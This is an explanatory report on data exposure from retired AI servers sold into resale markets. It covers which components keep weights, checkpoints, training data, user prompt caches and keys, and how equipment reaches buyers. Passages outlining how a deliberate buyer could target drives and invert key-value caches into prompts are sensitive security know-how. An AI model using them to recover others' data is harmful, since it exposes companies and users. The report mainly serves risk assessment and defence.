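# Data leakage from retired AI accelerators and servers sold into resale markets

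## What an AI server stores and what a leak through resale requires

AI servers are the computers on which companies train AI models and run them for users. Owners replace them after a few years, and some of the machines then pass to new users through brokers, online exchanges, auction sites or ITAD firms (IT asset disposition companies, which collect, erase, resell or recycle retired equipment). Data leaks through resale when a machine or one of its parts changes hands while still holding information that the new holder can read. This might be a trained model, the material used to build it, users' conversations, or keys to the owner's other systems. Owners guard against leaks through sanitization, which means erasing or destroying a device so that its data is infeasible to recover. The resale trade also has a second problem, diversion, which is the movement of controlled goods to a buyer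 or country that export rules do not allow. Smugglers can divert a machine whether or not it holds data, so the two problems need separate evidence.

Whether a leak is possible at all depends first on which parts of a server keep data once the power is off.

### One server, part by part

The DGX H100, a complete server from the chip designer NVIDIA, is a useful example because its parts list is public and other makers' eight-GPU servers contain the same kinds of parts. It has eight H100 GPUs, which are accelerators, or chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Each GPU is packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model and the data being processed while a job runs. The server also has 2 TB of main memory, used by two ordinary processors that run the operating system and feed data to the accelerators. Both kinds of memory need power to keep their contents. Dell's *Statement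 of Volatility*, a part-by-part account of a smaller AI server with four GPUs, lists main memory among the components that "lose their data immediately upon removal of power". A server being shipped to a buyer usually spends days unplugged, which leaves both kinds of memory empty.

The server's drives use flash storage, a non-volatile memory that keeps its contents without power. Two boot drives hold the operating system and mirror each other, so either one contains everything stored on the pair. Eight larger data drives, about 31 TB in all, hold working files. These are NVMe drives, fast flash drives attached directly to the server's PCIe bus. The server joins them into a single volume and spreads each large file across all eight, so a single data drive holds slices of large files but few complete ones.

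NVIDIA labels the data drives "data cache", which describes their use. NVIDIA's *Storage*, which covers the newer DGX GB200, explains that when a job first reads a dataset from shared storage, the server can automatically copy it to the local drives so that later reads are faster. Users and applications do not notice the copying, so the people who ran a job may not know that their data is on the server's own drives. The drives can also hold temporary copies of a model in training before these go to shared storage. Space used for such copies, or for model files, is called a checkpoint cache.

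Administrators reach the server remotely through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer inside the machine with its own processor and flash memory. In Dell's server, the BMC has 8 GB of flash for firmware, diagnostic tools and drivers. User programs and the operating system cannot write to this flash in normal operation, so model files should not end up there, although the BMC has its own settings. The trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores or protects cryptographic keys, also keeps its contents without power. The operating system can write to the TPM, and Dell gives its purpose as "storage of encryption keys". NVIDIA's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement* shows that the TPM on the DGX H100 is a small plug-in module that a technician can swap.

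Network cards carry traffic between the accelerators of different servers, and between each server and its storage. An ordinary card retains little besides its firmware when the power is off. The newer NVIDIA DGX B300, however, connects to its storage and management networks through two BlueField-3 data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processor, operating system and storage. Each BlueField-3 has a 128 GB solid-state drive for its operating system, logs and applications, so anyone who sells the card also sells the drive.

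Smaller memories are in less obvious places. Dell's table includes a storage controller card with 8 GB of backup flash, which receives the drives' cached data if the power fails, and a front-panel chip that stores the machine's service tag and a copy of its event logs. These parts can also leave the server at different times. NVIDIA's service manual for the DGX H100 has separate replacement procedures for the data drives, boot drives, memory modules, network cards and TPM. A drive that fails in its first year can leave long before the server is retired.

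### The equipment around it

Large models train on many servers at once, and much of the data is stored outside those servers. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a cluster built in units of 72 servers with two shared storage systems. A high-performance system feeds data to the accelerators, while a slower one holds users' home directories, shared working space and log files. Both keep their contents without power. Training datasets are kept on the shared storage, and the main copies of a model in training normally go there too. A retired storage server therefore seems likely to yield more data than a retired GPU server from the same room, even though the accelerators fetch a higher price.

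Switches, which direct traffic between the machines, also contain drives. NVIDIA's QM9700, the switch on the SuperPOD's InfiniBand storage network, has a 16 GB drive, and an Ethernet switch in NVIDIA's SN5000 series has a 160 GB drive. These drives hold the switch's operating system and configuration, which can remain there until somebody wipes the drive. NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand switches gives a command to do this. The configuration may describe the layout of the owner's network, but the drive is unlikely to hold a model.

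Newer designs arrange these parts differently but still include every kind. The GB300 NVL72 puts 72 accelerators in one rack across 18 trays, each with a boot drive, four cache drives and a DPU, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. The same design adds 12 management servers to run the cluster, each with two boot drives and two 7.68 TB data drives. In the version with Intel processors, these servers contain no accelerators, so a disposal plan that starts from a list of GPUs could miss them.

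### What a finder could do with the data

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's control or usage limits. They can also train it further for purposes the developer would refuse. For a company that sells access to a model and keeps its weights secret, the weights are probably the most damaging thing to lose.

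A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's state during training, from which training can resume. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its size for a common training method: 2 bytes per parameter for the working copy of the weights, plus 12 bytes for a more precise copy and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. A model with 40 billion parameters therefore has a 560 GB checkpoint, of which the working weights take up 80 GB. Someone who recovered the whole checkpoint could run the model or resume training it.

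Developers save checkpoints often because large training runs break down often. Han and colleagues cite 419 unexpected failures during a 54-day period of training Meta's Llama 3, nearly eight a day. A large model's checkpoint is seldom a single file, because the training software divides the model among many accelerators and each saves its own piece, or shard. A server's drives may therefore hold only the shards from its own eight accelerators, which can't run as a model on their own.

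Training data is the text, code, images or other material from which a model learns. Anyone who finds it can read it directly, without an accelerator or any knowledge of the model. The harm depends on the material. Leaking public web pages does little harm, but exposing medical records or a client's private documents is harmful in itself, and a competitor can learn how the developer works from a carefully prepared dataset.

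Users' data includes the prompts people type, the files they upload, the answers they receive, and the logs of all this. It also includes the key-value cache, which does not look like text. This cache holds intermediate results for every word or word fragment so far, so that the model does not have to compute them again as it writes an answer. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), the cache corresponds directly to what the user typed, and operators almost always process and store it unencrypted, even where they encrypt the user's connection. The cache normally sits in HBM and is lost when the power goes off. But NVIDIA now sells a shared storage tier that holds such caches outside the GPU servers, which adds another place to check at retirement.

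Keys, which here include passwords and access tokens as well as cryptographic keys, are the smallest of these items. A key file of a few hundred bytes may give access to a storage system that never left the owner's building. The owner can make a key worthless by revoking it at any time, but cannot revoke leaked weights or personal records.

### Four conditions for a leak

This data can leak through resale only if four things are true: someone wrote it to a part that retains it, it was still there when the part left the owner, the new holder can read it, and the new holder recognizes what it is while it still has value.

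A hypothetical company trains a model on a group of servers and later sells the data drives from one of them. Any one of four conditions would prevent a leak. The drives would never have held checkpoints if the training job saved them only to shared storage. A technician might have properly erased the drives before shipping. If the drives were encrypted and the company kept the key, the buyer could not read the data. And if the buyer formatted the drives that evening to store video, the checkpoint shards would be lost before anyone saw them.

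For data to leak through resale, it must have been written to a part that keeps it. Whether that happens depends more on configuration than on hardware. In the system that Han and colleagues built, checkpoints go to the server's main memory, a neighboring server's memory, and remote storage, so the local drives receive none. A cluster with identical parts could instead use its local drives as a checkpoint cache, which would leave copies on the drives that a reseller later handles.

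Data can leak only if it is still on a device when the device leaves its owner. Later jobs may overwrite old files, and the owner may sanitize the drive. But sanitization can fail, or miss a part that nobody knew held data, such as the drive on a DPU. A procedure that begins when the server retires also doesn't cover a faulty drive that the owner returned to the manufacturer two years earlier.

For data to leak, the new holder must be able to read it. Encrypted data is unreadable without its key, so an owner can sanitize it by destroying every copy of the key, a method known as cryptographic erase. The data drives in the DGX H100 encrypt themselves, but according to NVIDIA's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives*, they block unauthorized access only after the owner turns on locking. NVIDIA's tool for this does not cover the boot drives. Once locking is on, a data drive locks whenever it loses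 power, including when someone removes it. The server keeps the passwords in its TPM or file system and unlocks its drives automatically the next time it starts.

That arrangement protects a drive that leaves without its server. It looks much weaker when the whole server leaves, because the keys go with the drives. This is an inference from NVIDIA's description of the mechanism, not a reported case, but it means that assessing the risk from encrypted drives also requires knowing where the keys went.

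A leak also requires someone to recognize the data while it still has value. A folder with a company's name on it is easier to recognize than an unlabeled shard, which looks like any other large file of numbers. Data loses value at very different speeds: an access token may no longer work by the time the drive reaches its buyer, weights lose commercial value as better models come out, and a person's medical history stays sensitive for decades.

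Since all four must hold, the chance of a leak from a given part is a product:

P(leak) = P(written) × P(still there, if written) × P(readable, if still there) × P(recognized in time, if readable)

Suppose one owner in ten fails to erase and one in ten fails to encrypt. If these failures are unrelated, one owner in a hundred ships readable data, but if the same careless owners fail at both, one in ten does. The second case seems closer to how organizations behave, so multiplying separately measured failure rates is likely to give too low a figure.

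### Accidental finders and deliberate searchers

Most of these probabilities depend on the seller, but the last depends heavily on the buyer. Someone who wants a cheap server and finds data by accident will notice only what is obvious, such as a login screen with a company's name or a directory of readable documents. Most such buyers presumably reinstall the operating system without looking, and some who do look will tell the former owner.

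A deliberate searcher buys equipment for the data it may hold. They can choose sellers by their likely customers, recognize file types that mean nothing to others, and buy several lots from one source in the hope of matching slices of a volume or shards of a checkpoint. The search need not cost much, since the buyer can resell the hardware. Even a skilled searcher cannot recover data that was never written to storage or decrypt data whose key no longer exists. A searcher who understands the parts would skip loose accelerators, whose HBM is empty, and buy drives, storage servers and complete machines.

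Researchers who buy used drives to count what is left on them search as a determined buyer would, though for different reasons. Their results measure how much such a buyer would find, so they are better evidence of whether readable data remained than of how often an ordinary buyer would notice it.

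## How retired AI servers reach buyers

Operators often reuse an AI server for different work before selling it. When an operator installs newer accelerators for training, it can move the older ones to inference (running finished models for users) and later to bulk jobs where speed matters little. The operator remains responsible for the server's drives throughout. A server that cached training data in its first years may later store users' files and logs, and unless somebody erases the drives between jobs, they can hold data from both periods. If the operator rents its servers out, much of that data belongs to customers who will have no part in the eventual sale.

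### How long accelerators stay in use

Equipment resellers often describe a refresh cycle of two to three years. The investor Michael Burry used the same range in late 2025 to argue that large technology companies were overstating their profits. Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected life, so assuming too long a life makes each year's costs look too small. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reported Burry's estimate that this would hide $176 billion of costs between 2026 and 2028.

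Estimates of how long AI hardware stays in use conflict partly because they measure different things. NVIDIA now releases a new generation about every year, but this affects when large buyers add chips more than when they discard old ones. Companies depreciate servers over longer periods, which they choose with reported profit in mind. According to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five in early 2025, while Meta raised its own to five and a half in the same quarter. IntuitionLabs adds that these schedules cover servers and network equipment in general, so they are not estimates of how long a GPU lasts.

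Records of actual service suggest longer use. By Philpot's count, Microsoft's Azure cloud stopped renting out V100 GPUs in September 2025, about seven and a half years after their launch, and kept three older models for seven to nine years. CoreWeave, a GPU-rental company, has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the model came out in 2020. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes this as nine years after deployment, but it is the age of the design. Operators keep buying a model for some time after its launch, so the individual servers in both cases are probably younger than these figures suggest.

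The argument that AI chips have short useful lives is based on money rather than wear. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, published by Princeton CITP in December 2025, Mihir Kshirsagar argued that a data center with a fixed power supply earns more by replacing old chips with ones that do more work per kilowatt. He also pointed out that the rent for an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to around $2.50, which suggested weak demand for older chips.

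Rents have since risen, which counts against him. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly rate on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers renewed contracts two or three years old at the original rate. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), managers said that older chips rented for at least as much as they had years before, and that the company had raised prices by about 25% in July. CoreWeave benefits if investors believe that old chips last, but customers signing for several more years is good evidence that they do. The argument about power is weaker while operators can rent out every chip they have.

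Resale prices are harder to interpret. Barkr's index of used GPU prices, set at 100 in July 2024, reached 118.2 in March 2026. The price-data firm Silicon Data reported B200s selling for 158% of their original price, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026). Silicon Data's founder also runs a marketplace for used GPUs, so the figure comes from an interested party.

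The price rise has not extended to the oldest chips. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a cluster from second-hand parts, found V100s for about $60 each in bulk in March 2026, down from a launch price of $10,000. They put a used 40 GB A100 at $1,900, while the refurbished ones in Philpot's survey started at about $7,800. The gap is probably partly because the former were untested units on eBay and the latter were tested ones from a dealer. Both figures are asking prices, and private sales can be lower.

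The evidence therefore favors a working life of five years or more for accelerators that can still be rented out. A two- to three-year cycle may reflect how long the largest operators keep a chip on their most demanding work. By the time a server is sold, it may have been used for several purposes and by several tenants, and technicians may have replaced some of its drives.

### Brokers, ITAD firms and exchanges

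An owner who wants to sell can hand the equipment to an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm. The firm then holds the drives, and the contract should state who erases them. Hiring the firm generally does not end the owner's duty to the people whose data is on the drives. A broker may only introduce the buyer and seller and take a commission, without ever handling the equipment. In that case, the owner normally remains responsible for erasing the drives.

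Dealers sell used equipment as is, but they test refurbished equipment before selling it and may cover it with a warranty. Philpot found that refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones. Buyers pay this premium for evidence that the hardware works. Erasing the drives is a separate job with its own records, so a refurbished label does not show that anyone has done it.

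Online exchanges are a newer route to buyers. Compute Exchange, the marketplace run by Silicon Data's founder, began handling used H100s and A100s in July 2026. Buyers describe what they want, and the company matches them with suppliers and helps with shipping and payment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Requests have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. Such an exchange need not own the equipment, so the supplier presumably remains responsible for the drives. That supplier may be a reseller that never dealt with the first owner. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* describes a rival exchange that advertises "verified counterparties" and grades equipment as new, refurbished or used, but neither the verification nor the grade establishes whether a drive still holds data.

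Owners can also sell retired machines through auction sites without using an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm. PC Gamer's *There's still time to bid on this decommissioned petaflop supercomputer* describes the sale of a retired machine with 8,064 Intel processors, in which the buyer had to move the racks out of the building. When a buyer collects a machine directly from the owner, any drive the owner overlooked goes with it.

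### The 300-rack cluster on eBay

In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions, a hardware reseller in Minnesota, listed a retired AI cluster on eBay for $59.7 million. The cluster consisted of 300 racks with 9,600 A100 GPUs and 4,200 AMD processors. The seller offered free ground shipping, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. *Core 4 Solutions Lists $59.7 Million Ebay Core 4 Solutions Ai Cluster* (Hunt, 2026) adds that the seller would consider lower offers and that nobody had independently checked the specifications.

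ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) describes a rack as holding four servers with eight A100s each and three management servers with no accelerators. Across 300 racks, that makes 1,200 GPU servers and 900 management servers. ServerNews valued the accelerators, processors and memory at roughly $28.1 million, less than half the asking price, but considered the price reasonable given the included racks, cooling and network equipment.

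The listing ended on October 28, and PCWPlus.hu's *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet* could not establish whether the cluster had sold or the listing had expired. Hunt, ServerNews and PCWPlus.hu describe the processors and memory in detail, but none of them mentions drives or names the former owner. They also do not establish whether Core 4 owned the racks or was selling them for someone else.

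It is therefore unclear whether any storage was for sale. A working cluster of this size would have had thousands of drives, unless its servers started up over the network and kept everything on shared storage. Core 4 Solutions' other offers suggest that it often sells servers without drives. Its *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster*, priced at $2.6 million, itemizes the memory modules, the switches and even 215 cables of one type, but no drives. Its *AI Computing 80x Nvidia V100 32GB SXM2 GPUs + 200GB Switch*, at $105,000 a rack, also lists none. Neither offer states that the seller removed the drives, which would be stronger evidence than a missing entry.

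Some sellers include drives with the servers. Procurri's *NVIDIA DGX A100 Servers available!* lists ten drives in each server, two for the operating system and eight for data. dubizzle's *High performance AI server*, a classified advertisement for an eight-A100 machine in Dubai, gives the make and size of the machine's boot and data drives and identifies the data center where it ran. A buyer looking for data could start with advertisements like these, although the sellers may have erased or replaced the drives.

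### DumpsterCluster and the trade in parts

A dealer can also dismantle a server and sell its parts to different buyers. Responsibility then becomes harder to trace, because the drives, motherboard and GPUs may each pass through another dealer before being used again. The BMC and its stored settings can go with the motherboard. Whoever dismantles the server has the last easy chance to match each drive to the owner's records.

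Cao and colleagues built DumpsterCluster from discarded hardware to test whether old GPUs could still run language models economically. They bought V100s on what they call the secondary market, without naming a seller, for $215 each in May 2024 and $170 in July. A group of 128 GPUs in 16 servers cost about $32,000, including second-hand processors, memory, motherboards, network cards and switches. By March 2026, the same equipment would have cost about $22,000.

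Cao and colleagues tested the used GPUs under load before installing them, rejected unsuitable ones, and kept 10% more than they needed. They then ran the cluster for a year and recorded 58 incidents. Fifty needed only a reset or a restart, and eight required new hardware. Five of the failed parts were processors, two were network cards, and one was a GPU. They report a failure rate of about 6.25% a year, which they calculated by dividing all eight failures, not just the GPU failure, by the number of GPUs. The low GPU failure rate applies only to chips that had passed the initial test.

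Performance depended on the size of the model. With an 8-billion-parameter model and long prompts, the 128 V100s produced about 224,000 tokens (words or word fragments) a second, compared with about 63,000 for one new B200. With a 70-billion-parameter model, they produced about 1,500, compared with 37,000 for a $600,000 system of eight B200s. The old chips also used far more electricity per token, so they saved money only where power was cheap.

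The study measured cost, speed and carbon emissions, but did not test for leftover data. It shows that a buyer can get useful work from old accelerators without acquiring the drives once used with them. Core 4's V100 racks cost about $1,300 per GPU, including the servers, while a loose V100 with half the memory costs $60. Complete systems can evidently sell at a premium, which gives dealers a reason to keep some servers together even when they remove the storage.

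### Why drives often travel separately

Security is one reason to separate drives from servers. An owner who worries about data can pull the drives to erase or shred them and sell the rest of the machine without waiting. Drives also fit many kinds of server, so a dealer can sell them to customers with no interest in AI. In the forum post *Core 4 Hardware Deals* (2024), someone working with Core 4 offered 125 used 12 TB hard drives, with about 20,000 hours of use, at $95 each, which is more than a V100 now costs. There is no evidence that these drives came from an AI cluster, but the post shows that the same reseller sells drives separately.

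Higher drive prices have strengthened this incentive. Philpot reports that server flash drives became sharply more expensive from late 2025 into early 2026, and that used GPU servers often need new storage and memory before they can run. An operator that removes working drives can reuse them in its other machines or sell them while supply is short. Shredding them costs more than it did before, because the drives are worth more.

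Once a drive has been removed from its server, its usage history is easy to falsify. In January 2025 the German technology outlet Heise reported that customers had bought Seagate Exos data center drives as new and then found that they were used. Someone had reset the standard usage record, known as SMART, to show little or no use. Seagate's separate FARM log still showed the real usage, in some cases tens of thousands of hours. Heise's reporting suggested that the drives came from Chinese operations that had used them to produce Chia, a cryptocurrency based on storage space. Later in 2025, Malaysian authorities working with Seagate raided a workshop near Kuala Lumpur where workers had been resetting and relabeling used drives.

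The Seagate reports concerned fraud, not leaked data, and the drives apparently came from cryptocurrency farms rather than AI companies. But a drive with a false usage record may pass through dealers who believe it is new and see no reason to erase it. Low recorded hours are no evidence that a drive is empty, because resetting the usage log does not erase the files. If a buyer did find old data, they would have little chance of tracing who had failed to erase it.

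### When an operator fails

GPU-rental companies borrow heavily to buy equipment, and lenders often accept the chips as collateral. CoreWeave had $46.7 billion of property and equipment in August 2026, mostly GPUs, and paid $640 million in net interest in one quarter (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). That month, NVIDIA announced a plan with several large investment firms to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If a borrower defaults, the lender may be able to seize the equipment and sell it. In a bankruptcy, a court-appointed trustee or liquidator may sell it instead.

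When a company goes bankrupt, control of its drives passes to people who did not run the servers and whose main task is to recover money. The employees who knew which machines held customers' data, and who had the passwords needed to erase them properly, may already have left. The Canadian computer retailer NCIX is a documented example from outside AI. In 2018, the security researcher Travis Doering reported that, after NCIX went bankrupt, a seller was offering its old servers on Craigslist with unencrypted customer records still on them. The seller said they came from a warehouse where NCIX had stopped paying rent.

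This route seems possible for AI clusters but not yet established. In August 2026, CoreWeave described its near-term capacity as effectively sold out. While demand remains that strong, a lender would probably earn more by finding another operator for a seized cluster than by breaking it up. If the servers never lost power during such a handover, self-encrypting drives would stay unlocked and the accelerators' memory would keep its contents, so the new operator could receive data that an ordinary sale would have made unreadable.

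### Hardware that rarely reaches open sale

The resale market consists largely of NVIDIA hardware. Google has mostly rented out its TPUs through its own cloud instead of selling them, and Amazon does the same with its Trainium and Inferentia chips. Each company therefore decides when to retire the chips it designed, and has little need for a broker. Google also keeps its TPUs for a long time. Ma cites an analysts' note that Google was still running seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. An outside buyer would struggle to use such a chip without the maker's boards and software, so it has little resale value beyond its materials. The drives in the same servers are more standard parts and could still be sold if the owner released them.

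Recent NVIDIA servers are also scarce on the open market because AI laboratories hold on to them. SemiAnalysis found laboratories renewing their contracts for H100 and H200 clusters. Many laboratories rent these clusters for four or five years, so when the equipment is sold, the seller will often be a rental company rather than the laboratory whose model ran on it.

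## Weights, training data and user data on local drives

Most of the sensitive data on an AI server's drives gets there automatically. Training programs save copies of the model in case a machine fails, and programs that run finished models keep files on local drives to load them faster. When a laboratory rents the server, the laboratory's engineers usually configure these programs, so the rental company that later sells the machine may never learn which settings they chose.

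### How checkpoints reach a server's drives

During training, a model's weights sit in the accelerators' HBM. To save a checkpoint, the training program copies the weights and the rest of the training state into main memory, then writes them to files. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without stalling the accelerators. The weights change only in a short update at the end of each training step, so the program copies them while they are fixed and writes the files in the background. In some kinds of training, developers save a checkpoint after every step.

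The training software can simultaneously give each server a few consecutive layers of a large model, split individual layers among the GPUs inside a server, and run several copies of this arrangement on different training examples. Maurya and colleagues counted 204 files in one checkpoint of a 13-billion-parameter model divided among 16 GPUs.

*LLMTailor* (2026) describes a different practice with the same training library, DeepSpeed. Each GPU saves its own piece of the optimizer state (the extra values that the training algorithm keeps for each weight), but the weights usually go into a single file so that people can run the model at any time. Both descriptions are probably right for different settings. The single file makes a leak much worse, because the drive or volume that holds it contains the complete model.

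NVIDIA's *Local Checkpointing* lets the user choose whether each server saves its parts of a checkpoint on its own SSDs or on a RAM disk, a section of main memory that behaves like a drive and empties at power-off. The tool can also copy each part to other servers so that training survives the loss of a machine, so a server's SSDs may hold parts from other servers as well as its own. It automatically deletes broken and outdated checkpoints, but recovery depends on the latest complete one, which presumably stays on the SSDs after the job ends unless somebody removes it.

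Training jobs can also save checkpoints to local drives before copying them elsewhere. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes a job that saves each checkpoint to fast local storage and then uploads it to object storage. Supercomputer centers did something similar before large language models existed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a library called SCR that writes checkpoints to storage on each compute node and copies only some of them to the shared file system. A node's drives can therefore hold checkpoints that an inventory of the shared storage would miss.

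Common tools therefore support local checkpoints, though it is unclear how many operators use them.

### The arithmetic for a one-trillion-parameter model

The checkpoint size that Han and colleagues give for each parameter consists of a 16-bit working weight and three 32-bit numbers: the more precise copy of the weight, an average of recent corrections to it, and an average of their squares. In bytes:

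2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter

Maurya and colleagues report file sizes consistent with this formula. Their 13-billion-parameter model had 25 GB of 16-bit weights and 148 GB of optimizer state, a ratio of 5.9, compared with the formula's 12 ÷ 2 = 6.

A model with one trillion parameters therefore has about 14 TB of training state. The finished model, stored at 8 bits per weight, takes about 1 TB. NVIDIA lists eight 3.84 TB data drives in the DGX H100, for a total of 30.7 TB. If 128 of these servers share the training state equally, the sizes compare as follows.

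| Data | Size | Share of one server's data drives |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 8 bits per weight | 1 TB | 3.3% |
| Complete training state | 14 TB | 46% |
| One server's shard of the training state | 109 GB | 0.4% |

One server could hold two complete checkpoints of this model, or about 280 successive copies of its own shard. Software has little need to overwrite old files on drives this large, so a forgotten checkpoint could stay in place for years.

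Someone who finds one 109 GB shard has less than 1% of the model and cannot run it. But a competitor could probably work out much of an unpublished architecture from the shard, because the dimensions of the saved arrays match the model's layers and the training program stores configuration data beside them. A buyer who wanted the whole model would need the right set of servers, which might be fewer than 128 because the equal split is a simplification. If the run trained eight copies of the model on 16 servers each, and only one group saved the working weights, those 16 servers would hold all of them.

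### Whole models on inference servers

Operators start and stop copies of a model as demand changes, and each new copy has to load the finished weights onto an inference server again. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes a system named ServerlessLLM that speeds up loading by keeping model files on each server, in several layers of faster and slower storage. Other systems share the fetching of a model among several servers, but each server still holds its own copy of the weights.

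Local drives are fast enough for loading models. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) measured startup times for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, on a server whose four SSDs could together read 25 GB a second. At that speed, a 1 TB model would load in 40 seconds. Reading the weights from the SSDs instead of main memory changed the total startup time by only about 4%, because loading accounted for no more than a tenth of it. Operators can thus keep models on local drives, which cost far less than memory, with little effect on startup time. The result also slightly weakens the case for local copies, since an operator with a fast network might accept fetching the model from shared storage at each start.

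At least one large GPU-rental company, CoreWeave, has introduced a storage service for training code, checkpoints and weights that also caches data on its GPU servers' drives (CoreWeave, 2025). According to CoreWeave's *Local Object Transport Accelerator (LOTA)*, each server contributes 1 TiB of its local disks by default, and the cache keeps whatever a customer's programs read through it until newer data displaces it. A newly saved checkpoint goes to the shared service and reaches a GPU server's disks only when someone loads it, for example to resume training or run the model.

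LOTA can also scatter a large file across servers. Programs usually upload such files in parts, and the cache stores each part whole on a server it selects. In a cluster of 128 servers, the combined cache could hold about ten copies of the 14 TB training state, but a single server might hold only scattered parts of it. CoreWeave encrypts the cached data on disk, but anyone with administrator access to a running server can read it.

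How much of a model a finder can get from one inference server depends partly on how much memory its accelerators have. The DGX H100 has 640 GB of HBM, so the 1 TB model has to run across at least two of these servers. With two servers, each one's drives hold the complete model if the operator copied all the files to both, or about half if each received only the part it runs. A 4-bit version of the model would take up 500 GB and fit in one server's HBM.

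Losing a complete copy of a model's weights from an inference server is much more serious than losing a training shard. The weight files are usually in a standard format and stored with the configuration and vocabulary files needed to run the model. Someone who bought the whole server would also have suitable hardware.

### Users' prompts in offloaded caches

Inference servers also process what users type. They keep a model's intermediate results for each conversation in a key-value cache, which can grow too large for the accelerators' memory. If the cache is deleted, the server has to recompute those results, because each new message is normally sent with the whole conversation before it. *SARP* (Kong, Lin and Cao, 2026) cites records from two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, in which 95.7% of input tokens matched something already in the cache. Operators therefore move older parts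 of the cache to main memory, local SSDs or shared storage.

NVIDIA's *KVBM Guide* describes how the cache moves from the GPU to main memory and then to disk, if the operator has set aside disk space. A filter allows only cache blocks with a score of at least 2 onto the disk. Each block starts with a score of 1, which doubles when a request reuses the block and falls by 1 at intervals. A question asked once should therefore stay off the drive, but a long conversation, or a contract that a legal team keeps asking about, is more likely to end up there. NVIDIA added the filter to reduce wear on the SSDs, so the privacy benefit is a side effect, and operators can switch the filter off.

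NVIDIA's *KVBM Design* places the disk layer of the KV cache on the server's own NVMe drives, with remote storage as a further layer. *Swarm* (2026) proposes spreading the cache across several SSDs in parallel, which would leave part of it on each drive.

AI companies differ in whether they write these caches to drives. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and can move their caches to storage on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. This is the default for models newer than GPT-5.4, and customers cannot restrict those models' caches to memory. OpenAI has the same 24-hour limit on its own service and encrypts the stored cache. Both companies cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. Anthropic's *API and data retention* commits the company to holding the cache in memory and deleting it promptly after it expires, so an unplugged Anthropic server should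 contain no such cache.

A 24-hour limit protects conversations on a server that is retired in an orderly way, since the last ones expire long before a buyer sees the drives. It protects them less if the server breaks down with recent conversations on its SSDs, because a broken server cannot delete its own files. Encryption would then be the remaining safeguard.

Companies also disagree with researchers over how sensitive the cache is. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* accurately describes it as "essentially just a bunch of numbers internal to the model", with no raw text written to disk. However, *Shadow in the Cache* shows that someone who also has the model's weights can turn those numbers back into text. The researchers tested models with one to eight billion parameters on a sample of 1,000 real chatbot conversations. With the exact weights and some preparation, their best method recovered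 the prompts almost perfectly from any single layer of the cache they tested.

Results were worse when the attacker's weights differed from the model's. Against a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a purpose), an attacker with only the original version scored between 0.26 and 0.89 depending on the layer, where 1 is a perfect match in meaning. With the weights of a separately trained model, the attack failed completely. A finder who has a cache from a secret model but not its weights can therefore recover little from it. But an inference server may hold the cache and the weights on the same drives, and the finder can download the weights of an openly published model.

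The index of cached blocks could expose more than the cache itself. According to Kong and colleagues, many systems save this index to find the blocks again after a crash. Some indexes identify each block by a hash, a short code that does not contain the text. Others arrange prompts in a tree and may store the token sequences directly. Anyone with the model's vocabulary file could convert those tokens into words, without the weights. This risk is inferred from how the indexes work, since Kong and colleagues studied speed rather than privacy. They also note that losing the index leaves the cached blocks intact, so a drive can hold user data that the software no longer tracks.

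### Datasets, logs and credentials

Automatic caching copies training data to local drives. On NVIDIA's DGX H100, a preinstalled program, cachefilesd, manages this caching. NVIDIA's *Storage Architecture* says language model datasets generally fit in a server's local cache, while datasets of uncompressed images or high-definition video can easily exceed 30 TB.

That advice does not fit the largest language models. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, that is 60 TB, twice the capacity of one server's data drives. But each server reads only its own share of the data, which with 128 servers is about 470 GB, or less than 1%. Anyone who recovered that data could convert it to ordinary text with the model's vocabulary file. Fine-tuning datasets are usually far smaller, so one server can easily hold a complete set. They may also be more sensitive, because companies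 often build them from their own documents or customer records.

Other files accumulate without anyone planning to keep them. The DGX H100 comes with Docker, which runs programs from container images that bundle each program with everything it needs. A laboratory's images may include its own training code. vLLM saves compiled code on the local disk so that later starts are faster, and *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* notes that these files stay on the server that made them. They contain no weights but may reveal something about a model's structure. Logs commonly record user names, job names and file locations, and sometimes prompts.

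Crash dumps are less predictable. When a program fails, the operating system can write a copy of its memory to disk to help engineers find the cause. The copy may include weights, prompts, passwords or anything else the program was using. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* describes an experimental feature that saves the state of a running GPU program so that new copies can start quickly. Crash dumps and snapshots both save to files the memory contents that would otherwise be lost when the power is turned off.

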